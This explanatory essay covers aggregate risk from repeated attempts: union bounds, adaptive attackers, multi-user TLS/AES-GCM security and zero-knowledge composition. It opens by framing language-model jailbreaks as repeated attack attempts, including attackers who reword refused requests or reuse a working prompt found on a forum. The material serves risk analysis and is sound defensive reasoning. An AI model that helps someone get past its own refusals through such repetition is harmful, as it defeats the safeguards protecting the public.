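# Per-attempt failure bounds and aggregate risk: why a tiny jailbreak probability per query can become a large one across millions of users

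## How small failure probabilities add up

People who test a language model for safety usually report how often it fails per attempt. In each attempt, somebody sends a prompt to try to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. A prompt that gets such help is a jailbreak, and the chance that a single attempt succeeds is the per-attempt failure probability, p. A deployed model faces many attempts by many people, and for some harms one success is enough. The relevant measure for those harms is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds. Much of the mathematics comes from cryptographers and privacy researchers, who faced this problem well before chatbots existed. A cipher, for example, also has to stay secure over more than one use.

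Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1 in a million, independently of the others. A single attempt will almost surely fail. Across a million attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Across a billion attempts, the expected number of successes is about 1,000, and the chance of none is below 10⁻⁴³⁴.

Popular chatbots operate at this scale. OpenAI told a press briefing in December 2026 that some 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, up from just over 900 million in February, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites an OpenAI study which acknowledges that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause double counting. This matters little here, because aggregate risk depends on the number of messages, not users. The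 official message count dates from July 2025, when OpenAI told the news outlet Axios that ChatGPT answered 2.5 billion queries a day, as Kumar (2025) reported in *ChatGPT now answers 2.5 billion queries a day*. The count has probably grown since, as the number of users has, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

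Only a fraction of these messages are attacks. If that fraction were one in 10,000, a figure made up for illustration, 2.5 billion messages a day would include 250,000 attempts. With p at one in a million, the developer should expect an attack to succeed about every four days. If only one message in a million were an attack, the chance of at least one success over a year would still be about 60%.

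### Independent attempts and the union bound

The 63% comes from a short derivation. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is the product of n such factors, (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one success is the opposite of no success, so

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is very close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, so it depends almost entirely on the product np. When np is 0.01 the aggregate risk is about 1%, when np is 1 it is 63%, and when np is 3 it is 95%. A developer who wants no more than a 1% chance of any success in a billion independent attempts needs p to be about 10⁻¹¹, a hundred thousand times smaller than one in a million.

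Independence is a strong assumption. Attempts against one model all meet the same weights and the same safety training, and attackers copy each other's wording, so successes may well cluster. A second rule does without the assumption. The union bound is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances:

aggregate risk ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, which is np if every attempt has the same p.

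The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is never larger than the sum of the attempts' separate chances of success, even if the attempts are not independent. This is because the number of successes is at least one when any attempt succeeds and zero otherwise, so the average number of successes is at least as large as the chance of any success. That average equals the sum of the separate chances.

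A padlock with a four-digit code shows how much dependence between attempts can change the overall chance of success. Each guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. An attacker who never repeats a guess has a 50% chance of opening the lock within 5,000 guesses, which equals np. The formula for independent attempts gives only 39%, which would be correct for someone who guesses at random and may repeat codes. An attacker who enters the same code 5,000 times has only a one in 10,000 chance overall, since all the attempts succeed or fail together. The independence formula can therefore be too low or too high. The union bound, np, is never too low, but it is uninformative once np reaches 1.

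The product np is only an upper bound on aggregate risk. A developer can use it to argue that the risk is low, but a critic cannot use it to argue that the risk is high, because the true figure might be near p if attempts overlap heavily. The critic would need to show that each new attempt has at least probability p of succeeding even after all earlier ones have failed. The aggregate risk is then at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Claims that a jailbreak somewhere is "almost certain" depend on this condition, and people who make them seldom state it.

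### The chance of one failure and the number of failures

The product np is also the expected number of successes, and this value is exact even if the attempts are not independent. A billion attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, give 1,000 expected successes whether the successes are spread evenly over time or all fall in one week.

For many small harms, the expected number of successes is the right measure. If each success yields a rude message or a paragraph of bad advice, then 1,000 of them do roughly 1,000 times the damage of one, and a developer can weigh that total against the cost of a better filter. But if a success yields usable instructions for a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people, most of the loss comes with the first one. The relevant measure is then the probability of at least one success, which cannot exceed 100% even as the expected number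 keeps growing.

When attempts depend on each other, the chance of at least one success can change greatly even if the expected number of successes doesn't. Suppose a million attempts all succeed or all fail together, with p again at one in a million. The expected number of successes is 1, the same as for independent attempts, but the chance of at least one is one in a million instead of 63%. If that unlikely event happens, all million attempts succeed. Clustering therefore leaves the average harm from the rude messages unchanged but makes the weapon case far safer.

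Not every successful attempt leads to harm. The person may have been a tester or a curious teenager, or may lack the materials. If a success leads to harm with probability h, independently of everything else, ph replaces p in both formulas. The results are lower but depend on n in the same way.

### Attackers who learn from earlier attempts

Real attackers usually read the refusal, reword the request and try again, rather than fixing a list of prompts in advance. An attacker who chooses each attempt based on earlier responses is called adaptive. Whether the union bound still holds against an adaptive attacker depends on what kind of claim p is.

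Suppose first that p is a worst-case bound, meaning it holds for every attempt an attacker could choose, whatever happened before.

1. Just before attempt number i there is a history: all the earlier prompts and responses, and anything the attacker has worked out from them.
2. By assumption, for each possible history and each prompt the attacker might send next, the chance of success is at most p.
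3. An adaptive strategy is a rule that picks the next prompt from the history. Whichever prompt the rule picks, step 2 covers it. Averaged over all the histories that could have come about, attempt i therefore succeeds with probability at most p.
4. This is true of each of the n attempts, so by the union bound the chance that at least one succeeds is at most np.

This argument does not require the attempts to be independent or the attacker to be naive. It also leads to a slightly tighter bound. If all earlier attempts have failed, the next one fails with probability at least 1 − p. Multiplying these probabilities over n attempts gives an aggregate risk of at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so under a worst-case bound the formula for independent attempts is an upper limit on the risk.

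This argument requires the per-attempt bound to hold "whatever happened before." If the padlock had a light above each digit that came on when that digit was right, any code written down in advance would still have a one in 10,000 chance of opening it. But an attacker who entered 0000, then 1111, and so on up to 8888 would then know every digit, because a position that never lit up must hold a 9. They would be certain to open the lock by the tenth attempt, although ten times one in 10,000 is only 0.1%. The union bound is still valid, but the one in 10,000 figure applies to guesses fixed in advance, and the attacker's later guesses depend on the lights.

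Someone chose the padlock's code once, and each response revealed part of it. A language model's weights are also fixed, and every response carries some information about them. A defence that draws fresh random numbers for each query is more likely to satisfy step 2, because the history contains no information about numbers that haven't been drawn yet. Someone still has to prove that the limit holds for every possible prompt.

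Most published failure rates for language models are instead average-case rates. A tester runs a fixed set of prompts, or draws prompts from some distribution, and reports the share that succeed. Suppose a set of a million prompts contains one that works every time and 999,999 that never work. The average rate is one in a million. An attacker who draws prompts from the set at random has the 63% chance of success computed above after a million tries. An attacker who has read the working prompt on a forum succeeds on the first attempt, and one who keeps repeating a prompt that doesn't work never succeeds. The average is accurate for the first attacker but almost no help in predicting results for the other two, and it doesn't cover prompts that the tester didn't think of.

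An average-case rate is still the right number for estimating accidental failures. If the test prompts resemble what ordinary users send, np is a fair estimate of how many of those users will get a bad response by accident. It is no longer a fair estimate once someone deliberately searches for prompts that cause failures.

### Negligible functions and the security parameter

Cryptographers use "negligible" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech, where it can describe a one-in-a-million chance. Their definition accounts for a large number of attempts.

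The definition starts from a security parameter, a whole number k that the designer can raise. The lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* give as examples the length of a key, the output length of a hash function, and the length of the random challenge in a protocol for proving one's identity. As k grows, the honest participants' work should grow only like a polynomial in k (such as k² or k³), while an attacker's work "hopefully" grows faster than any polynomial. For most systems, nobody has proved that no faster attack exists.

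A function f(k) is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial, meaning that f(k) · q(k) tends to zero as k grows, for every polynomial q. The function 2⁻ᵏ is negligible because it halves each time k increases by one, but 1/k³ is not, because multiplying it by k³ always gives 1. In the slides' definition of secure encryption, an attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them, and guesses which one it was. A blind guess is right half the time, so the scheme counts as secure if no efficient attacker can beat one half by more than a negligible amount.

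Suppose the probability of failure per attempt is a negligible function f(k), and an efficient attacker makes q(k) attempts, where q is a polynomial. By the union bound, the aggregate risk is at most q(k) · f(k). This is also negligible, because multiplying it by any polynomial r(k) only multiplies f(k) by another polynomial, q(k) · r(k), and the result still tends to zero by the definition of negligible. If f(k) = 2⁻ᵏ and the attacker makes k³ attempts, the risk per attempt falls much faster than the number of attempts grows, so the bound drops from about 6 × 10⁻⁸ at k = 40 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at k = 80 and 6 × 10⁻³³ at k = 128.

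An attacker on an encryption scheme often gains only a slight advantage in telling two things apart, but that advantage might add up over many samples. The same slides address this with the hybrid argument. Suppose no efficient attacker can tell data source A from data source B using a single sample, except with negligible advantage. Now give the attacker three independent samples, all from A or all from B. These two cases are the ends of a chain, BBB, ABB, AAB, AAA, in which each step changes one sample. If an attacker can tell the ends apart with advantage a, the advantages over the three steps must sum to a, so they average a/3. That attacker can then be used to attack a single sample of unknown origin, by placing it in one of the three positions at random, generating the other two samples to match the chain, and giving it all three. This attack has advantage a/3, or a/n when there are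 n samples.

Seeing n samples therefore multiplies the attacker's advantage by at most n, as in the union bound. The proof requires that the attacker can generate samples from both sources without help, because the attacker must use them to fill the remaining positions.

A fixed constant such as 10⁻⁶ is not negligible in this sense, because it stays the same as k grows, and multiplying it by the polynomial k gives a function that grows without limit. Strictly, the term applies to functions, so no single number is negligible, not even 2⁻¹²⁸. But 2⁻¹²⁸ is one value of a function that shrinks as k grows, and a measured failure rate usually has no such function behind it. If 2⁻¹²⁸ turned out to be too large, the designer could reach 2⁻²⁵⁶ by doubling the key length, with modest extra computation for honest users. Someone who has measured a jailbreak rate of 10⁻⁶ has no comparable parameter to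 adjust.

### Computing power and live interactions

Real systems run at a particular value of k, and engineers quote it in bits. They use two rather different scales.

Computational security limits attackers whose computing power is finite, and 128 bits is a typical level. It means roughly that the best known attack takes around 2¹²⁸ operations. An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted message can work on it privately, on as many machines as money will buy, and the victim will notice nothing. Computing power therefore matters a great deal, and the margin has to be enormous. At a billion billion guesses per second, going through all 2¹²⁸ keys would take some ten trillion years. (An attacker who would be content with any one of many keys calls for a separate calculation.)

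Statistical security holds against attackers with unlimited computing power, and 40 bits is a common level. Suppose a verifier checks identity by picking one of 2⁴⁰ challenges at random, and an impostor can prepare an answer to only one of them. The impostor succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. More computing power doesn't help, because the verifier hasn't yet picked the challenge when the impostor prepares the answer. The impostor can only try again in another live interaction with the verifier. A 40-bit key would be far too short, since an attacker making a billion guesses per second could search every key in 18 minutes. But 40 bits is often enough for live interactions, where one try per second for a year has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of success.

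The table gives the aggregate risk for independent attempts at three values of p.

| p | n = 10⁶ | n = 10⁹ | n = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ (about 9 × 10⁻¹³) | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.09% | 60% |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10⁻³⁹) | 3 × 10⁻³³ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |

In the middle row, 40 bits are enough for a billion interactions but not for a trillion. A trillion live interactions with any one system used to be unrealistic. At its 2025 rate of 2.5 billion queries a day, ChatGPT reaches a trillion in 400 days, although hardly any of those queries are attacks. In the bottom row, the attempts may be guesses on the attacker's own hardware, where a trillion is a small number, but even 10²⁷ guesses would leave the risk near 3 in a trillion.

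A language model doesn't fit neatly on either scale. When the developer runs the model on its own servers, every attempt is a live interaction that the developer can count, slow down or cut off, as with statistical security. But computing power may still help an attacker, who can search for promising prompts on another model first. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run attempts on their own computer, and nobody knows the total number of attempts, n.

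Cryptographers derive a figure like 2⁻¹²⁸ by counting the possible keys and arguing, from assumptions about which computations are hard, that an attacker can do little better than guess. Testing gives much weaker bounds. If a tester runs N independent attempts on a model and sees no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average failure rate is below about 3/N. To hold aggregate risk to one in a million over a trillion attempts, the per-attempt failure probability p would have to be at most about 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming that by direct testing would take 3 × 10¹⁸ attempts without a failure, or more than three million years at 2.5 billion attempts a day, and the result would still be only an average-case rate.

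## Internet encryption with one key and with billions of keys

When a browser opens a secure web page, it and the website use a protocol called TLS, currently at version 1.3, to agree on a fresh secret key and encrypt their traffic with it. An intelligence agency that records traffic in bulk may not care whose key it recovers. Every additional key gives it another chance, so the number of keys, u, corresponds to n above.

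### Security for one user and for many

Cryptographers define security through games. In the single-user game, an attacker sees one user's public key and a ciphertext, then guesses which of two messages the ciphertext hides. This is the earlier test with the public key added. The attacker's advantage is the chance of answering "the first" when the first message was encrypted, minus the chance of answering "the first" when the second was. Blind guessing has advantage 0, and an attack that always works has advantage 1.

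A scheme can meet a weaker standard, that nobody can recover a whole message from its ciphertext, and still fail with just three users. *Public-Key Encryption in a Multi-user Setting* (Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali, 2000) gives the example of basic RSA encryption. Each user publishes a large number N, and a sender encrypts the message m as the remainder of m³ on division by N. Recovering m from one such remainder seems infeasible. But if the sender encrypts the same m for three users, an attacker can easily use the three remainders to compute the remainder of m³ on division by the product N₁N₂N₃. Since m³ is smaller than that product, this remainder is m³ itself, and an ordinary cube root gives m. The union bound doesn't help here, because the attack works only by combining the three encryptions and never breaks any of them separately.

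The multi-user game of Bellare and colleagues therefore lets the attacker see related messages encrypted under different keys. Each of u users has an independent pair of keys, and a challenger flips one coin for all of them. The attacker can send any user pairs of equal-length messages, left and right, choosing each pair after seeing the earlier ciphertexts. Every user encrypts the left message of each pair if the coin came up heads, and the right one if it came up tails. The attacker wins by guessing the coin, so breaking any one user's encryption is enough.

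### Where the factor u comes from

Bellare and colleagues prove that the advantage in the multi-user game is at most uq times the largest possible advantage in the single-user game, where q is the number of messages each user encrypts. They use the hybrid argument again, with a chain of users. Suppose first that each user encrypts one message.

1. Put the users in a row. In world 0 all of them encrypt the right message, and in world u all of them encrypt the left one. In world j the first j users encrypt the left message and the rest encrypt the right one.
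2. Suppose an attacker M can tell world u from world 0 with advantage a. As in the earlier chain of samples, the u steps between neighbouring worlds contribute a/u each on average.
3. Use M to build an attacker S for the single-user game. S receives one public key from the challenger. It picks a position j at random, assigns that key to user j, and generates the other u − 1 pairs of keys itself.
4. S runs M and answers its requests. For users before j, S encrypts the left message. For users after j, it encrypts the right one. When M sends a pair to user j, S passes the pair to the challenger and returns the challenger's ciphertext.
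5. If the challenger encrypted the left message, M has been in world j. Otherwise it has been in world j − 1. S gives the same answer as M, and averaged over the random choice of j its advantage is a/u.
6. If no single-user attacker with about this running time has an advantage above ε, then a/u is at most ε, and a is at most uε.

The loss arises in step 3 because S has only one real challenge and must guess where to put it, while M may be exploiting a different user. When each user encrypts q messages, S must choose among uq positions, which gives the factor uq. (S can encrypt user j's other messages itself, because the encryption key is public.) The argument also covers adaptive attackers, since S answers each request as it arrives and ε limits any single-user attacker, whatever its strategy.

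No general proof can give a better bound. Bellare and colleagues show how to turn any secure scheme into one whose single-user advantage is at most 1/(uq) higher, but whose multi-user advantage is at least 0.6. Luykx, Mennink and Paterson (2017), in *Analyzing Multi-Key Security Degradation*, explain that the construction adds a rare event that lets the attacker win easily. If each of uq encryptions triggers such an event with probability 1/(uq), then np is 1, and the chance of at least one event is again about 63%.

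Some schemes, such as El Gamal encryption, avoid this loss. El Gamal works in a large finite group with a fixed public element g. A user publishes gˣ and keeps x secret. A sender picks a random y and sends gʸ, together with the message multiplied by gˣʸ. The scheme is secure if the decision Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, meaning that someone who sees gˣ and gʸ can't tell gˣʸ from a random element of the group. Anyone can turn one instance of this problem into many fresh ones, all genuine if the original was genuine and all random if it was random. S can therefore place its single challenge in every position at once, without guessing. Bellare and colleagues show that, for any number of users and messages, an attacker's advantage against El Gamal is at most twice the advantage against the decision Diffie–Hellman problem, plus a tiny term.

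They removed only the factor u from the bound for the Cramer–Shoup scheme, which also withstands attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. The factor q remained, and nobody at the time knew how to remove it even for a single user.

### Searching for any one of a billion keys

Once a TLS connection is open, both ends encrypt with the same secret key, most often using AES-GCM. AES is a block cipher, which uses a key to scramble 128 bits at a time. GCM is a mode of operation, a procedure that applies the block cipher repeatedly to encrypt a long message and attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. Each message needs a nonce, a number that must not repeat under the same key and often comes from a counter.

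*The Multi-user Security of GCM, Revisited* (Hoang, Tessaro and Thiruvengadam, 2018) describes how an attacker could attack many such keys at once, using an idea of the cryptographer Eli Biham. Suppose u users all encrypt the same known text with the same nonce, for example a standard greeting when the counter is at zero. The attacker stores the u ciphertexts in a table, encrypts the greeting under a trial key and looks for the result in the table. If the result matches a user's ciphertext, the trial key is almost certainly that user's key. Each trial encryption therefore tests one key against all u users.

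An attacker who tries T keys against u users has about a uT/2¹²⁸ chance of finding at least one user's key. With 2⁶⁴ trials, the probability of success is 2⁻⁶⁴ against one user and 2⁻³⁴, or one in 17 billion, against 2³⁰ users (about a billion). A good chance of success takes about 2¹²⁸ trials against one user but only about 2⁹⁸ against a billion. At a billion billion trials per second, this reduces the time from ten trillion years to ten thousand. The union bound is close to exact here because an actual attack gains nearly the full factor u.

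The designers of TLS 1.3 made this attack much harder by randomising the nonces. The two ends of each connection compute each nonce by combining the counter with a secret random number they share, so two users whose counters are both at zero almost always use different nonces. Each of the attacker's trial encryptions uses one chosen nonce and can match only users who used the same one. With 96-bit nonces and a billion users, hardly any two users will share a nonce at the same point in their connections, so the table loses its value, much as a random salt defeats a precomputed table of passwords. TLS 1.2 already had a weaker form of this protection, with 32 random bits per connection, so among 2³⁰ users an average of 0.25 would share any given nonce.

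The designers adopted this method before anyone had proved how much it helps. Bellare and Tackmann (2016), in *The Multi-User Security of Authenticated Encryption*, gave the first formal analysis and described the method's purpose as a defence against mass surveillance. They treated AES as an ideal cipher and showed that randomising nonces makes GCM more secure against multi-user attackers in many practical settings. Hoang and colleagues point out that their bounds were not tight and covered attackers who try to read messages but not those who try to forge them.

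Hoang and colleagues then proved tight bounds for both kinds of attacker. Leaving out small constants, trial keys contribute about 128 · T/2¹²⁸ to their bound, a term that doesn't depend on the number of users. For T = 2⁶⁴ this is 2⁻⁵⁷, which is somewhat worse than the 2⁻⁶⁴ for guessing one user's key but about eight million times smaller than the 2⁻³⁴ that the attack achieves when nonces coincide. The generic product is a valid upper bound, but a protocol change that adds almost no overhead keeps the real risk far below it.

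### Why more keys need not weaken GCM

AES-GCM can also be attacked without guessing keys. Under a fixed key, AES never produces the same output block for two different inputs, whereas a truly random source would occasionally repeat a block. An attacker who sees enough data can notice the missing repeats. After σ blocks, effects of this kind give the attacker an advantage of at most roughly σ²/2¹²⁸, and the generic argument multiplies that bound by u.

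Luykx and colleagues wanted to know why nobody had found an attack that came near the multiplied bound. Such an attack would have to be remarkably efficient. They calculated that to match the success chance of an attacker targeting ten thousand keys, a single-key attacker would need a million times more data than the multi-key attacker uses on each key. They then proved that the factor u is unnecessary for GCM.

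The four-digit padlock illustrates this if the attacker has many padlocks, each with its own random code, and needs to open only one. Trying 5,000 different codes on one padlock gives the 50% chance found earlier, because every wrong guess rules out a code. The chance drops to 39% if each guess is made on a different padlock, because a wrong guess on one rules out no codes on the others. Having more padlocks therefore doesn't help the attacker when the total number of guesses is fixed.

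Luykx and colleagues call a game progressive if an optimal attacker who has not yet succeeded has at least as good a chance against a key they know more about as against one they know less about. They prove that in a progressive game the best attacker gains nothing from having many keys. Forging GCM's tags can be reduced to such a game. The tag depends on a secret value in a polynomial, and each failed attempt rules out a batch of candidates for that value. Confidentiality needs a slightly different argument. Because the bound contains σ², doubling the data under one key quadruples the advantage, so an attacker does better by collecting all the data under one key than by splitting it between two.

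The condition fails for a cipher with weak keys. Luykx and colleagues cite Midori64, which has 2³² weak keys among its 2¹²⁸ keys. A single query shows whether a user has a weak key, and recovering it then takes only about 2¹⁶ steps. An attacker who finds a strong key should move on to the next user. Attacking 2¹⁶ users this way is about 2¹⁶ times more likely to succeed than attacking one, and takes only about twice the computation. Whether the number of targets matters therefore depends on whether a failed attempt makes another attempt on the same target more or less likely to succeed.

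Using more keys can still make AES-GCM as a whole less secure, despite the proof for GCM. Luykx and colleagues replace AES with an ideal random permutation in their proof. The insecurity of the real system is at most that of GCM with the ideal cipher plus that of AES itself. More keys don't change the first term, but they increase the second, because finding any one of many AES keys is easier than finding a specific one. The bound also rises if a billion users each send more data, because σ counts the blocks of all users together.

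The difference between the two bounds affected the design of TLS 1.3. An earlier analysis by Luykx and Paterson multiplied the single-key bound by u, which gave data limits so low that the TLS working group required a mechanism for changing keys during a connection. Luykx and colleagues argued that this mechanism might add unnecessary complexity. A later result by Hoang and colleagues gives a reason to keep it. Their bound replaces the term σ²/2¹²⁸ with σB/2¹²⁸, where B is the largest number of blocks that any one key encrypts, so changing keys more often makes the bound smaller.

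### Limits on data and forgeries

Engineers have to turn these bounds into counts that software can track. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026) collects the formulas for AES-GCM and the other common algorithms for authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD), which protect both the secrecy and the integrity of messages. It is a draft from the Internet Research Task Force, which studies long-term questions about internet technology. In late November 2026 it was waiting for approval by the task force's chair and had not yet been published in the RFC series, where internet standards appear.

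An application's designers first choose the largest attacker's advantage they will accept. They then use the bound to calculate how many messages the application may encrypt and how many forgeries it may reject before reaching that advantage. The software counts both and switches to a new key before reaching either limit. For a single key, the TLS targets are 2⁻⁶⁰ for confidentiality and 2⁻⁵⁷ for integrity. In an example with a target of 2⁻⁵⁰ and messages the size of a typical internet packet, Günther and colleagues allow about 6 billion messages under one AES-GCM key.

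If nobody has proved a multi-key bound for an algorithm, the rule is to multiply the single-key advantage by the number of keys, u. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2021) had to do this for ChaCha20-Poly1305, the main alternative to AES-GCM, and for CCM, a third family, so they divided the tolerated advantage by u. Researchers have since proved multi-key bounds for both, and none of the formulas in the 2026 draft includes u explicitly. The formulas count messages and forgery attempts across all keys.

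For AES-GCM with randomised nonces, the combined advantage is at most (q + v)LB/2¹²⁷, where q is the total number of messages, v the number of forgery attempts, L the maximum length of a message in blocks, and B the maximum number of blocks encrypted under one key. Suppose 2³⁰ keys each protect 2²⁰ messages of 2⁷ blocks, with few enough forgery attempts to ignore. Then q is 2⁵⁰ and B is 2²⁷, so the bound is 2⁻⁴³. If the users split the same traffic among 2⁴⁰ keys, with 2¹⁰ messages each, B falls to 2¹⁷ and the bound to 2⁻⁵³. Using more keys therefore makes this bound about a thousand times smaller, although the generic rule would suggest that more keys mean more risk.

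The limits on forgery can be much tighter. One version of CCM shortens the tag to 64 bits to save space, so a random tag passes with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. With the target again at 2⁻⁵⁰, Günther and colleagues allow only 2¹³, or 8,192, forgery attempts across all keys, a limit that a billion devices would have to share. When TLS runs over an ordinary reliable connection, it closes the session after one failed decryption, which stops repeated attempts against that session. But Hoang and colleagues note that an attacker can spread attempts over many users, which makes a coordinated attack much harder to detect.

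These limits apply to the first successful forgery. Günther and colleagues warn that with some algorithms, later forgeries can be noticeably easier than the first, so an attacker's expected number of successes may be much larger than the bound suggests.

They also say that the acceptable advantage "could be higher" when many keys are in use, because the attacker isn't aiming at any particular one. They let each application choose the figure. This is reasonable from a single user's point of view. If an attacker breaks one of 2³⁰ equally exposed keys, the chance that it belongs to a given person is 2⁻³⁰, and the damage may be limited to one connection. The reasoning fails when a single success harms everyone, as with the weapon instructions considered earlier. In that case the aggregate risk has to be low enough, however many targets share it.

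### The price of an extra key bit

Cryptographers can tolerate multiplying an attacker's chance of success by the number of users because each extra key bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so halves the chance that a given trial succeeds. Thirty extra bits offset a billion users. AES also has a version with 256-bit keys, which scrambles each block in 14 rounds instead of 10. With that version, an attacker who tried 2⁶⁴ keys against 2³⁰ users would succeed with probability 2⁻¹⁶², even if all the nonces coincided.

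Longer keys also protect against attackers with more computing power. Günther and colleagues estimate that 2⁸⁰ AES operations, which give a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of finding one 128-bit key, would have cost a large but not completely implausible sum in 2025. The same work has a 2⁻¹⁷⁶ chance of finding a 256-bit key. Longer keys do not raise the data limits, which depend on the block size. Both versions of AES use 128-bit blocks, and Günther and colleagues give the same limits for both. An application that reaches those limits has to change keys more often or use a different algorithm.

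All these figures assume that attackers have no method much better than the known ones, and new research can weaken that assumption. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the real one. The attack, found with one of the company's AI models, did not affect any system in use.

In November, Anthropic announced results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that if designers scaled up the affected US standards in a certain way, security against quantum attacks would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. At the sizes in use, however, the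 new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. CIRG expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level each application can support. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, but urged organisations to move faster and cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

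## Privacy mechanisms and zero-knowledge proofs used more than once

When many people use a secure public-key encryption scheme, an attacker's advantage grows by at most a known factor. But other guarantees can hold for one run and fail completely on the second. Cryptographers discovered this in zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

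*Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum, 2021) describes a classic example by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. The prover knows how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, and wants to prove this without showing the colouring.

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of every point. A commitment is like a locked box: the verifier can't see inside, and the prover can't change the contents.
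2. The verifier picks one line.
3. The prover opens the boxes at its two ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

The verifier sees two different random colours, as anyone would expect. But a single run is weak evidence. If the network has 1,000 lines and a cheating prover's colouring is wrong on only one of them, each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the cheat. Reducing the cheat's chance of escaping to 2⁻⁴⁰ takes about 28,000 runs. The proof must therefore be repeated without revealing the colouring to the verifier.

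Cryptographers define "without revealing anything else" by requiring a simulator for every efficient verifier, including one who cheats. The simulator is an efficient program that, without the prover's help, produces fake conversations that nobody can efficiently distinguish from real ones. The verifier could therefore have worked out alone anything they can work out from a real conversation. In the colouring example, the simulator guesses which line the verifier will pick, puts two different colours at its ends and fills the other boxes with junk. If the verifier picks another line, the simulator restarts the verifier and guesses again. With 1,000 lines, this takes about 1,000 tries.

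### A second run that reveals the secret

*On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Krawczyk, 1990) presents a protocol that satisfies the original definition of zero-knowledge in one run but not in two. The protocol uses a set S of long strings. No efficient algorithm can find a member of S except with negligible probability, and a random member looks just like any random string. The prover has unlimited computing power and can recognise members. The verifier begins by sending a string. If the string is in S, the prover answers a yes-or-no question that no efficient algorithm can solve. Otherwise, the prover sends back a random member of S.

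In a single run, the verifier almost never sends a string in S, so it receives a string that looks random, which a simulator can easily fake. In a second run, the verifier sends that string back and gets the secret answer. The attack's chance of success rises from negligible on the first run to 100% on the second because the first response gives the attacker the string needed for the second.

Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, fixed the problem by strengthening the definition. In their auxiliary-input version, the verifier can start with any extra information, and a simulator given the same information must still produce convincing fakes. Goldreich and Krawczyk's protocol fails this test in a single run, because a verifier that starts with a member of S gets the secret answer, which a simulator given the same string can't compute.

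Under the stronger definition, a protocol remains zero-knowledge when run any polynomial number of times in sequence. The proof of this result treats everything the verifier has learned by the end of one run as extra information for the next, so the simulators can also run in sequence. A hybrid argument then shows that anyone who could tell the whole simulated sequence from a real one could also tell a single simulated run from a real one. Goldreich and Oren also showed that every zero-knowledge proof known at the time met the stronger definition. The colouring proof is therefore safe to repeat 28,000 times in a row, and its simulator needs about 28 million tries in total.

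### Runs that overlap

Repeating a proof 28,000 times one after another requires many messages back and forth. Running all the copies in parallel would be much faster, with one message for all the commitments, one for all the choices of line, and one to open all the boxes. But the simulator would then have to guess all 28,000 lines correctly at once, which would take about 1,000²⁸⁰⁰⁰ tries.

A cleverer simulator might conceivably avoid this. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that no simulator of the usual kind, which runs the verifier as a black box, can do so for a three-message proof with a negligible chance of cheating, unless the verifier could have solved the problem alone. They also constructed a protocol that meets even the strong definitions in one run but leaks a secret when two copies overlap. It uses a huge family of hidden sets, and the verifier can choose between two versions of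 the protocol:

- In version A, the prover names one of the sets at random and later reveals a secret if the verifier can produce a member of it.
- In version B, the verifier names a set and the prover supplies a random member.

Each version is harmless alone. Extra information doesn't help the verifier much, because there are 2ⁿ sets, where n is the length of the statement, and an efficient verifier can store members of only a tiny fraction of them. But a verifier running both versions at once can wait for the prover to name a set in version A, request a member of that set in version B, and submit it in version A to get the secret.

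Nobody would design such a protocol for actual use, and for decades it was unclear whether natural proofs had the same problem. Holmgren and colleagues showed that the colouring proof does, if a lattice problem called learning with errors is hard and the prover commits to the colours by encrypting them in a standard way. Their cheating verifier chooses the lines by applying a public hash function to all the prover's commitments. Anyone can later recompute the hash, so the verifier can show the record of the conversation to other people as a proof. The researchers constructed a hash function for which nobody can efficiently fake such a record for a network that has no valid colouring. A simulator would have to produce these records for networks that do have one, without being given the colouring. It could therefore be used to tell the two kinds of network apart, which is believed to be infeasible.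 So no simulator exists, and the verifier has gained a record they couldn't have made alone. A specially designed commitment scheme might still avoid the problem.

The earlier argument about adaptive attackers relies on each attempt ending before the next begins. When an attempt takes several messages, an attacker can use what they learn in one unfinished attempt to continue another. The bound on each attempt must then hold regardless of what happens in other unfinished attempts, as well as what happened in earlier ones.

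*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) includes this requirement in its definition of security. The definition starts from an ideal process in which everyone hands their inputs to a trusted party. For a zero-knowledge proof, the trusted party would check the evidence and tell the verifier only that the statement is true. A real protocol is secure if, for any attacker against it, a simulator could do the same damage in the ideal process.

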